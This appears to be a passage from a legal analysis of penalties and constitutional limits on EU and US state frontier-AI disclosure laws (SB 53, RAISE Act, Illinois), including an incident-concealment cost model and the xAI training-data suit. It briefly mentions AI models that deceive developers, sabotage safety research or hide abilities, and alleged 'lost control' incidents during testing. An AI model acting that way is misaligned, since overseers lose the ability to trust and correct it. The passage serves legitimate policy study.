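The Commission can fine a developer for negligence, so it does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it. A developer that reported three incidents when its logs recorded five could face a fine if nobody had checked the logs. A mistake made despite reasonable care should not lead to a fine.

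When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take account of commitments the developer made under Article 93 or in the Code of Practice. Article 101 does not say how much weight to give those commitments, and the Commission had fined nobody under it by early December 2026, so developers have no precedent.

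Article 101 grants the power to impose fines only. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a charge that grows until the company complies, but only where it explains how to set the amount. The Digital Services Act expressly allows such penalties, up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Under Article 101, a developer that refused access to a model for six months would probably face one fine at the end, increased because of the delay, which gives it less reason to comply early than a daily penalty would.

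### From preliminary findings to a decision

Before the European Commission can fine a developer, it must set out its case in preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 gives the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing. The March draft allowed only 14, according to PPC Land. The reply is limited to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, although companies can request one in EU competition cases.

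The developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the rest of the file without redactions, and they cannot show it to the developer. These limits protect rivals and victims who gave evidence, but they could weaken the defence, because the developer's own engineers may be best able to spot an error in a technical report and may never see the full version.

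The outside advisers have one week to ask the Commission for a version of a document that they can share with the developer, and the Commission will agree only in exceptional cases. The Commission can also withhold especially sensitive documents from the advisers, and its internal papers stay closed to everyone.

No rule sets a date by which the Commission must finish, apart from the five-year limitation period. For a continuing breach, the five years start when the breach stops. A developer that hides a reportable incident could argue that its breach was complete on the day it missed the deadline. The Commission could answer that the duty continues until the developer reports, which seems the better reading. The five years would then not start while the developer stays silent.

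### Challenging a fine in the EU courts

The EU's Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines, which means it can cancel, reduce or increase them. An appeal could therefore leave the developer with a larger fine, although EU judges have the same power in competition cases and have seldom used it to raise a fine.

Litigation can take much longer than the useful life of a frontier model. In 2009, the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for anticompetitive conduct. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024. Challenging a fine does not automatically suspend the duty to pay it, but companies in competition cases often provide a bank guarantee instead of paying while the case continues. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, not counting any time a court suspends enforcement.

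### Penalties under the state acts

All three state acts allow penalties when a large frontier developer fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or violates its own safety framework. Illinois also allows penalties for failing to undergo the independent audit. None of these provisions requires the state to prove intent or negligence, though the maximum penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

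| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Each later violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney general | Attorney General |
| Private lawsuits under the act | By certain employees, over retaliation | None | None |

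The New York figures come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* and the Illinois ones from the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*.

Lawmakers had considered much larger sums. Amendments cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. New York's earlier penalties, preserved in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)*, were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. That version also let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The current section mentions only monetary penalties, so the attorney general would have to rely on other state law for such an order. When Illinois's governor signed the state's act, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Strict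 AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

The acts do not define what counts as a single violation. One missed report is presumably one violation, but a developer that hides an incident may also break other rules by sending the state a summary of internal risks that omits the incident, publishing a misleading statement about its safety record and ignoring the response procedure in its own framework. If a court counted these as four violations, the maximum fine in California would be $4 million. The maximum could reach $10 million each in New York and Illinois if the last three counted as "subsequent" violations, although a developer would argue that the word refers to violations after an earlier penalty.

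The attorney general must prove the violation in a civil case, and the developer can contest both the facts and the amount. In New York, however, DIGIT can itself impose the $1,000-a-day penalty for a missing disclosure statement, or for false information that a developer fails to correct, after giving notice and holding a hearing, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Illinois gives its emergency agency the same power.

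In California, an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue over retaliation. SB 53, in the text published by AGORA, makes such a case easier to win than an ordinary employment claim. The employee has to show only that protected whistleblowing probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. If the employee wins, the court can also order the developer to pay their legal fees.

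Members of the public cannot sue for the penalties in any of the three acts. A person injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and a missed report might help as evidence.

A subpoena does not depend on these acts, so refusing one has a different consequence. The attorney general can ask a judge to order the company to comply. If the company disobeys the order, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it until it complies. Breaking a federal export-control order is riskier for executives, because the Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

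### The first alleged breach of SB 53

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the act took effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching the duty to follow its own framework by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the company had promised (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

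OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's published safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, requires special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing the model.

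OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

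Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The last criticism is hard to answer because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so OpenAI could have amended the wording first. The act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers false statements, not a failure to follow the framework, so OpenAI would still have to persuade a court that its reading was right. But a case decided on a company's choice of words could also lead other developers to write vaguer frameworks, which would be harder to break.

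California's Department of Justice would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no suit for penalties under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The state sued OpenAI in November, but the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

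### When concealment stops paying

A rough calculation shows how differently EU and state penalties affect a large company. The example is the developer whose stolen weights someone used in March 2027 to attack a hospital, seriously injuring a patient. That developer must report to the EU and all three states. The calculation assumes that its turnover in the preceding financial year was €10 billion and that one euro equals one dollar. The exchange rate hardly affects the result.

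The EU can fine a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover up to 3 percent of that amount. The maximum fine is therefore €300 million, about 11 days of turnover. If each state proves one first violation, the state fines can total at most $3 million, which is less than three hours of turnover.

Suppose also that disclosure would cost the company €30 million in lost customers, delayed work and legal fees. Call this cost C, the total fine F and the chance of detection p. A developer that reports the incident pays C. One that conceals it pays nothing if it goes undetected and C + F if it is caught, because detection also makes the incident known. The expected cost of concealment is p × (C + F), so reporting costs less when p is greater than C ÷ (C + F).

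With state penalties alone, reporting is cheaper only if the developer thinks the chance of detection is above 91 percent (30 ÷ 33). Adding the maximum EU fine lowers that threshold to 9 percent (30 ÷ 333). If the Commission imposed only a tenth of its maximum, the threshold would be 48 percent (30 ÷ 63).

| Cost of disclosure | States only (3 million) | States and a tenth of the EU ceiling (33 million) | States and the full EU ceiling (303 million) |
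|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 77% | 23% | 3% |
| 30 million | 91% | 48% | 9% |
| 100 million | 97% | 75% | 25% |

The cost of disclosure matters as much as the fine. A state report might cost the developer far less than €30 million if it stayed confidential. Higher state penalties would be of limited help. If California and New York could each claim the $10 million that lawmakers once considered, the state-only figure would still be 59 percent with a disclosure cost of €30 million.

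### What the calculation leaves out

The chance of detection depends heavily on the incident. A hospital under attack will investigate, and the police may trace the attack to the stolen model, but an incident inside the company's own network may have no outside witness. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Most of those incidents were probably not reportable under SB 53, but the gap suggests that outsiders may know little about a company's tests.

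A developer that conceals an incident also has to leave it out of its regular summaries to the states. If the AI Office later requests information, the developer could have to either admit the omission or give a false answer, which is a separate ground for a fine. Any employee who knows about the incident could also report it.

A company caught hiding an injury would probably lose more customers than one that reported it promptly, but the calculation treats those losses as equal. It also leaves out other lawsuits. The patient could claim damages, and California could sue under its Unfair Competition Law, as it has sued OpenAI. That law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with repayment of money wrongly obtained. At that rate, 400 violations would match one maximum penalty under SB 53, and violations can add up quickly when a company misleads the public. In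 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related one on false advertising.

All of this makes concealment less attractive than it looks from the table, but detection does not guarantee a fine. The developer might settle or show that the incident was not reportable, and any payment could be years away. If only half of detected concealments led to the maximum fines, the figure for a €30 million disclosure cost would rise from 9 to 17 percent.

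Many missed reports will probably involve no such calculation, because a compliance officer may decide in good faith that an unclear definition does not cover the event. The state acts do not require intent, and the EU can punish negligence, so a possible fine gives that officer a reason to report in doubtful cases. But a maximum fine of $1 million gives a company with billions in revenue little reason to report, particularly if the report could lead to a lawsuit for much more.

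## Constitutional limits on what US states can compel developers to disclose

If California or New York sues a developer for penalties, the developer can argue that the state had no right to demand the information. The US Constitution gives it four main grounds: freedom of speech, the limits on state regulation of interstate commerce, the protection of private property, and the ban on unreasonable searches. No court had publicly ruled on SB 53 or the RAISE Act on any of these grounds by early December 2026, so rulings on similar laws are the best guide.

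Many of the closest cases come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California. New York and Illinois are in other circuits, where judges may consider these rulings but need not follow them.

### How courts test compelled speech

The First Amendment stops the government from forcing people to express a message as well as from silencing them. In 1977, for example, the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not make drivers display the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on their licence plates. Companies have this protection too, but courts allow a good deal of compulsory business disclosure. A judge has to choose among three tests, and the choice often decides the case:

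- Strict scrutiny applies when a law compels a particular message outside commerce. The state must have a compelling interest that no less restrictive measure would serve. Few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to most rules on commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a sale. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
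- The *Zauderer* test applies to factual, uncontroversial disclosures about what a company sells. The disclosure need only be reasonably related to a legitimate state interest, without being unduly burdensome.

The easiest test for a state to pass is named after Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they could still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld Ohio's requirement to disclose those costs, because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about its own terms.

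In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that the test did not apply because the notice described the state's services and concerned a controversial subject. But the majority wrote that it was not questioning long-established health and safety warnings. California could cite that statement in defence of SB 53.

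### Reports to the state in the Ninth Circuit

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to two California laws that required companies to report to the state. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, the law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* made large social media platforms explain how their terms of service defined and dealt with hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. The court objected that completing such a report would force platforms to take a position on politically charged questions.

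The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* made online businesses identify how their services might harm children. California argued that the First Amendment did not cover confidential reports to an agency. The court disagreed and held that the law required companies to give opinions on a controversial subject.

Judge Lucy Koh's opinion in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that these cases subject every compulsory report to strict scrutiny unless it counts as commercial speech. The case concerned an Oregon law that required drug companies to report the prices, costs and profits of certain drugs and to explain large price rises. Koh pointed out that governments already require reports on taxes, chemicals and injuries from medical devices, and that two other federal appeals courts had refused to treat routine reports as compelled speech.

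Koh would have asked first whether a report forces the company to express a political or ideological view, and applied strict scrutiny only if it did. The court did not adopt this approach, because Oregon won under either approach. It treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part, arguing that the explanations of pricing strategy were not commercial speech.

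On 9 November 2026, the court ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case closer to the questions that SB 53 raises. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a divided panel held that California could probably require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that the state probably could not require them to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or to publish assessments of their financial risks from climate change.

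The preliminary ruling addressed which side was likely to win, and the full court or the Supreme Court could still review it. But its distinction between facts about a company's own operations and predictions about an uncertain future matters for AI because the state acts require both.

### Confidential incident reports

The four items in an incident report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act are mostly facts about the developer's own model. A report that someone stole the model's weights and injured a patient contains no political opinion, and it resembles the injury reports that medical device makers already file.

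Confidentiality, however, makes an incident report harder to classify as commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit treated drug prices and emissions as commercial speech partly because buyers or investors could use the information, but a confidential report does not reach any customer. If a court accepted the strict reading of the 2024 cases, the state would have to defend a four-item form under strict scrutiny.

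The state's best answer is that the same reasoning would threaten requirements to file tax returns and thousands of other ordinary documents. It could also argue that the duty passes even strict scrutiny, because a model's deception of its own developer may leave no evidence outside the company, and a short, plain statement is about the least the state could require.

A challenger also has the strongest argument against having to report deception, because the developer must decide whether the event demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a judgement about the future. But the report still concerns something a particular model did, and the developer can add its own view of how serious it was.

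### Published safety frameworks

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect model weights and respond to incidents. This framework is easier to defend as commercial speech than a confidential report, because the company writes its own procedures and customers can use the information to decide whether to trust a model.

A challenger would compare the framework with the social media reports in *X Corp.*, because the state defines "catastrophic risk" and the company must organise its answer around that definition. Some people in the industry think fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated, so the company could argue that the law forces it to treat a contested idea as real.

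This comparison seems weak. A developer can describe how it tests whether a model helps with pathogens without saying that such help is likely, and SB 53 does not stop the developer from writing that it considers the risk remote. Testers can also investigate whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, whereas the definition of hate speech is largely a matter of values.

### Published assessments of risk

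When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. After *Sanchez*, this requirement is the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the climate-risk law failed because it required companies to predict matters such as future legislation and reputational harm, and to make value judgements about how climate change should shape their plans. The court treated these as subjective statements on a politically contested subject.

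A statement that a model "does not pose a significant risk of mass casualties" is a prediction too. It depends on who will use the model, how well its safeguards will work and how much danger the developer considers acceptable.

California could argue that AI assessments rely more on evidence about the product itself. A developer can report that a model completed 12 of 40 steps in a simulated attack, much as a carmaker can report crash test results. The act also requires a summary of work the company has done under its own framework, so the company does not have to form a new opinion for the state. A court might therefore uphold the duty to publish test results but object to requiring developers to state what those results mean for society.

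If strict scrutiny applied, the alternatives that the court named in *Sanchez* would make the state's case harder. Morrison Foerster reports that they included encouraging voluntary disclosure and regulating emissions directly. California first tried to regulate model safety more directly in SB 1047, then chose transparency as the milder option. Yet disclosure requirements may be harder to defend under the First Amendment than direct safety requirements.

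Evidence that disclosure makes models safer would help California defend SB 53. WilmerHale notes that the judges relied on studies in which companies that had to report their own emissions cut them by about 7 to 8 percent. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so California has no comparable record of safer models. In the drug-price case, Koh accepted that common sense could show how information helps buyers, and cited a Supreme Court ruling that common sense can sometimes be enough even under strict scrutiny. But California could not count on a court accepting common sense in place of evidence. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule in *Sanchez* on suppliers' and customers' emissions failed strict scrutiny partly because the state had submitted no relevant evidence that such reporting reduces emissions.

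The RAISE Act's risk assessments might fare better in court. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld Vermont's requirement that manufacturers label lamps containing mercury and New York City's requirement that chain restaurants post calorie counts. It applied the *Zauderer* test in both cases, although neither rule was mainly about deceptive advertising. But a calorie count is a much simpler fact than an estimate of catastrophic risk.

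### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

A pending case could settle some of these questions for AI. xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California on 29 December 2025 over Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect three days later. The act requires developers of generative AI models released since January 2022 to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

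xAI's complaint called the act a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company made three claims:

- The act takes its trade secrets without compensation.
- It compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.
- It is unconstitutionally vague, because it does not specify how detailed the summary must be.

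Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, examines the speech claim in more detail. xAI argued that the act discriminates by content because it exempts some models for security, aviation and defence. xAI also suggested that the act was partly motivated by concern about the political subject of bias in AI. Sokhansanj considers the first argument weak and notes that the act does not require developers to report on bias. xAI's broadest argument is that the *Zauderer* test should apply only to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale.

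In January 2026 xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the act while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not the likelihood an injunction requires. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

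xAI's competitors made its position harder. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries, which Sokhansanj thinks would weaken xAI's case if California accepted them as sufficient. xAI would then have to explain why it could not write an equally general summary without revealing a secret.

On appeal, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The main dispute is over the level of scrutiny. xAI wants strict scrutiny, Bernal used the intermediate test, and California wants the most lenient one (Transformer, *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed a brief supporting the state, joined by 28 scholars and organisations (S.T.O.P., 2026, *xAI LLC v. Bonta*). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues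 for stronger speech rights, also sided with California on the speech claim. It argued in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

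California's free-speech argument looks stronger than it did before *Sanchez*, which came nine days before the hearing. A three-judge panel must normally follow an earlier panel's published decision, and a summary of training data consists of facts about the developer's own product. The court could also rule for California without deciding much about the Constitution, by agreeing that xAI offered too little evidence.

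The effect of a win for xAI on SB 53 and the RAISE Act would depend on the court's grounds. If the court held that compelled factual statements count as commercial speech only in advertisements, all the public disclosure requirements in both acts would be at risk. A ruling based on vagueness or trade secrets would do less damage. xAI has also joined the Justice Department in challenging Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

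### Whether a state AI law regulates the whole country

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

Courts almost always strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses from other states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each apply the same computing and revenue thresholds to developers wherever they are based. SB 53 falls most heavily on California companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. The RAISE Act exempts New York's Empire AI consortium, but the consortium does not compete with these companies for customers.

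Courts apply a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) to state laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. Such a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its fruit in the state, mainly so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The Supreme Court struck down the order, which would have required a new packing plant costing about $200,000.

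Opponents of state AI laws often argue that a developer trains one model and writes one safety framework for the whole country, so California's rules in effect apply nationwide. Pork producers made a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere, so farmers in Iowa and North Carolina would have to rebuild their barns or lose a large market.

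The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' lawsuit. All nine justices rejected a near-automatic ban on state laws with large effects outside the state. They disagreed about how to apply the *Pike* test, but six agreed that courts can still apply it to laws that do not discriminate.

After *Ross*, a state AI law's national effects alone are not enough to defeat it. SB 53 is also easier to defend than the pork law, because a developer can comply without changing its product. The developer must follow the framework it publishes, but it chooses most of the contents. The burden is mainly writing documents and sending reports, and a challenger would struggle to show that it clearly exceeds the benefit of an earlier warning about stolen weights or a dangerous model.

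The burden could grow if many more states passed similar laws with conflicting requirements. Different reporting deadlines are inconvenient, but a developer can meet them all by following the shortest. Developers would have a much stronger case if one state required them to disclose a detail that another state prohibited them from disclosing.

States also have trouble regulating activity with no connection to them. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit struck down part of a California law that required a royalty on artworks sold in other states only because the seller lived in California. The RAISE Act avoids this problem by requiring a link to New York. SB 53's reporting duty does not expressly require a link to California, so a developer with no business, staff or users there could object. A court would probably read the act as requiring such a link, and the largest developers all have one.

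Even a weak claim can be expensive to defeat. Koh recounts that the trial judge in the Oregon drug case refused to rule for either side on the dormant Commerce Clause before trial.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research on its pesticides in order to sell them. Whether disclosing that research was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted it. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in that period could be a taking. After 1978 the law gave companies notice that the agency might disclose some data, so Monsanto could not claim to have expected secrecy.

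SB 53 is in a strong position under this rule because developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, and the state must leave trade secrets out of its public summaries. Sokhansanj contrasts these protections with AB 2013, which requires publication and also covers models released before the law existed.

But the promise of confidentiality also limits, in practice, what the state can publish. If California published the technical details in a developer's confidential incident report, the developer could argue that it had submitted them under that promise, as Monsanto did with its data between 1972 and 1978. The act lets officials share reports with other parts of government, but they must first consider the risk to trade secrets.

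A warning in a statute may not always protect the state. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that selling raisins is not a special government benefit that officials can make conditional on giving up property. A developer could argue the same about selling access to a chatbot. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A requirement to publish a model's full training recipe would face the same objection, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires this.

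The right to redact can keep information from the public. Under Oregon's drug law, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and the state had published none of them, according to Koh. SB 53 is meant to limit such withholding by requiring developers to describe and justify each redaction and to keep the full document for five years.

### Subpoenas and inspections

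The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, but it gives companies only modest protection against a government demand for documents. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a federal agency's order for reports on how companies were complying with an earlier court ruling. Under *Morton Salt*, a demand must be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the investigation. The agency does not need evidence of wrongdoing and may demand information just to check that a company is obeying the law.

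OpenAI's best objection to Alabama's subpoena is that it is too broad. A judge who agreed would probably limit the dates or subjects and enforce the rest. OpenAI could not refuse by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination, which does not cover corporations.

The duty to report incidents is also safe under the Fourth Amendment. In 1974, the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that required banks to report large cash transactions, even though the reports could help prosecutors.

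Officials normally need a warrant or the company's consent to inspect its premises or examine its records on the spot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand. It held that a hotel must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing. The Court noted that it had relaxed the usual limits for only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards.

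SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not authorise inspections, so this question has not arisen. A state that wanted to place its own evaluators inside a developer would have to provide for a warrant or an independent review, or persuade a court to add frontier AI to that short list.

### From the safest provision to the most exposed

On these precedents, the states' demands for information rank as follows, with the safest at the top.

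| Demand | Main objection | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|
| New York's disclosure statement | Compelled speech | Names, addresses and owners are routine facts that express no opinion |
| Attorney general's subpoena | Excessive breadth | A judge can narrow it without striking down any law |
| Confidential incident report | Compelled speech outside commerce | It describes a past event in a few lines and resembles many existing reports |
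| Published safety framework | The state's definition of catastrophic risk | The company describes its own procedures and can redact trade secrets |
| Confidential summary of internal-use risk | Compelled predictions, as in *NetChoice* | Only officials see it, but it contains judgements and does not inform any buyer |
| Published assessment of catastrophic risk | Compelled predictions, as in *Sanchez* | It most closely resembles the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected |

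If a court struck down the risk assessments, the other duties would probably survive. Koh wrote that judges should normally invalidate only the unconstitutional part of a state law. The status of the remaining duties could still be uncertain for a long time. In *Sanchez*, the appeals court rejected one emissions rule, approved the others, and sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the approved rules could stand without the rejected one.

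## Federal attempts to displace state AI disclosure laws

Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act even if both laws survived every constitutional challenge. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. President Trump and his allies in Congress have tried since 2025 to override state AI laws, but by early December 2026 they had not displaced any of the three frontier acts.

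### Express, field and conflict preemption

Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. When Congress deregulated the airlines, for example, it prohibited states from regulating air fares, routes and services, as Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains. A similar AI statute might prohibit states from requiring frontier developers to report incidents. It would preempt California's reporting duty even if developers could easily comply with that duty.

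Courts can infer field preemption even if no statute expressly overrides state law. They do so when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, as it did with the safety of nuclear power plants. If Congress created an agency to license every large training run, with detailed rules on testing and security, a court might find that California could not require a second licence.

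Federal law also overrides state law when the two conflict. If Congress required developers to keep a theft of model weights secret while the FBI investigated, and a state required them to announce it within three days, no developer could comply with both laws. A state law can also conflict with federal law by defeating Congress's purpose. If Congress promised confidentiality so that developers would report more, a state probably could not publish the same reports with the companies named.

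All of this depends on a federal law that deals with the subject, and Congress has passed none on incident reports or safety frameworks for frontier models. A law that only encourages good practice is unlikely to be enough, because voluntary standards leave plenty of room for binding state laws. Andy Jung, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation in WLF (2026), argues that federal agencies could occupy the whole field under a Senate bill that would give a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing body. That seems doubtful, because the bill concerns voluntary best practices.

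### Why an executive order is not enough

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, treaties and federal laws priority over state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can change other people's legal duties only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules, even though he was trying to carry out an international court's judgment.

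Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only within the authority Congress has given them. An order telling an agency to preempt a state law therefore has no effect unless an existing statute authorizes the agency to issue such a regulation.

### The moratorium of 2025

In 2025, congressional Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill. Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the provision to require states to comply with the moratorium in order to receive certain broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

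Republicans also failed to attach a moratorium to other must-pass legislation (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). California enacted SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote.

### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, until Congress passed one, gave federal agencies several ways to pressure the states.

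| Instrument | Deadline | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | In existence since 9 January; the department has joined one suit, against Colorado |
| Commerce Department review naming "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | No public sign of it |
| Notice cutting some broadband funds to states with those laws | 11 March 2026 | No public sign of it |
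| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce review | Waiting for the review |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement on state laws that alter AI outputs | 11 March 2026 | A draft, out for comment since July |
| Recommendation for legislation | None | White House framework of 20 March |

The Commerce review matters most for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The order required the department to identify any law that may "compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution. Both acts could fit that description if the department accepted the free-speech arguments against them.

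But the department had not published the review by 22 June, according to WLF, and nothing suggests it has since. It has therefore not publicly named either act as onerous. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in February asking him to include Colorado's AI Act and the RAISE Act in the review, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The order singled out only the Colorado law.

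The funding condition could put pressure on a state without any ruling on its AI law. The order tells agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants unless a state promises not to enforce the law while it receives the money. California might decide that a grant is worth more than enforcing SB 53. However, Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* notes that funding conditions must be unambiguous, related to the purpose of the programme and not coercive. Reporting stolen model weights has little connection to building broadband networks.

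The two commissions also have limited power to displace state laws. Any FCC standard would need a clear link to communications services. In 2016 an appeals court overturned a similar FCC attempt, which would have preempted state limits on city-owned broadband in North Carolina and Tennessee, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*.

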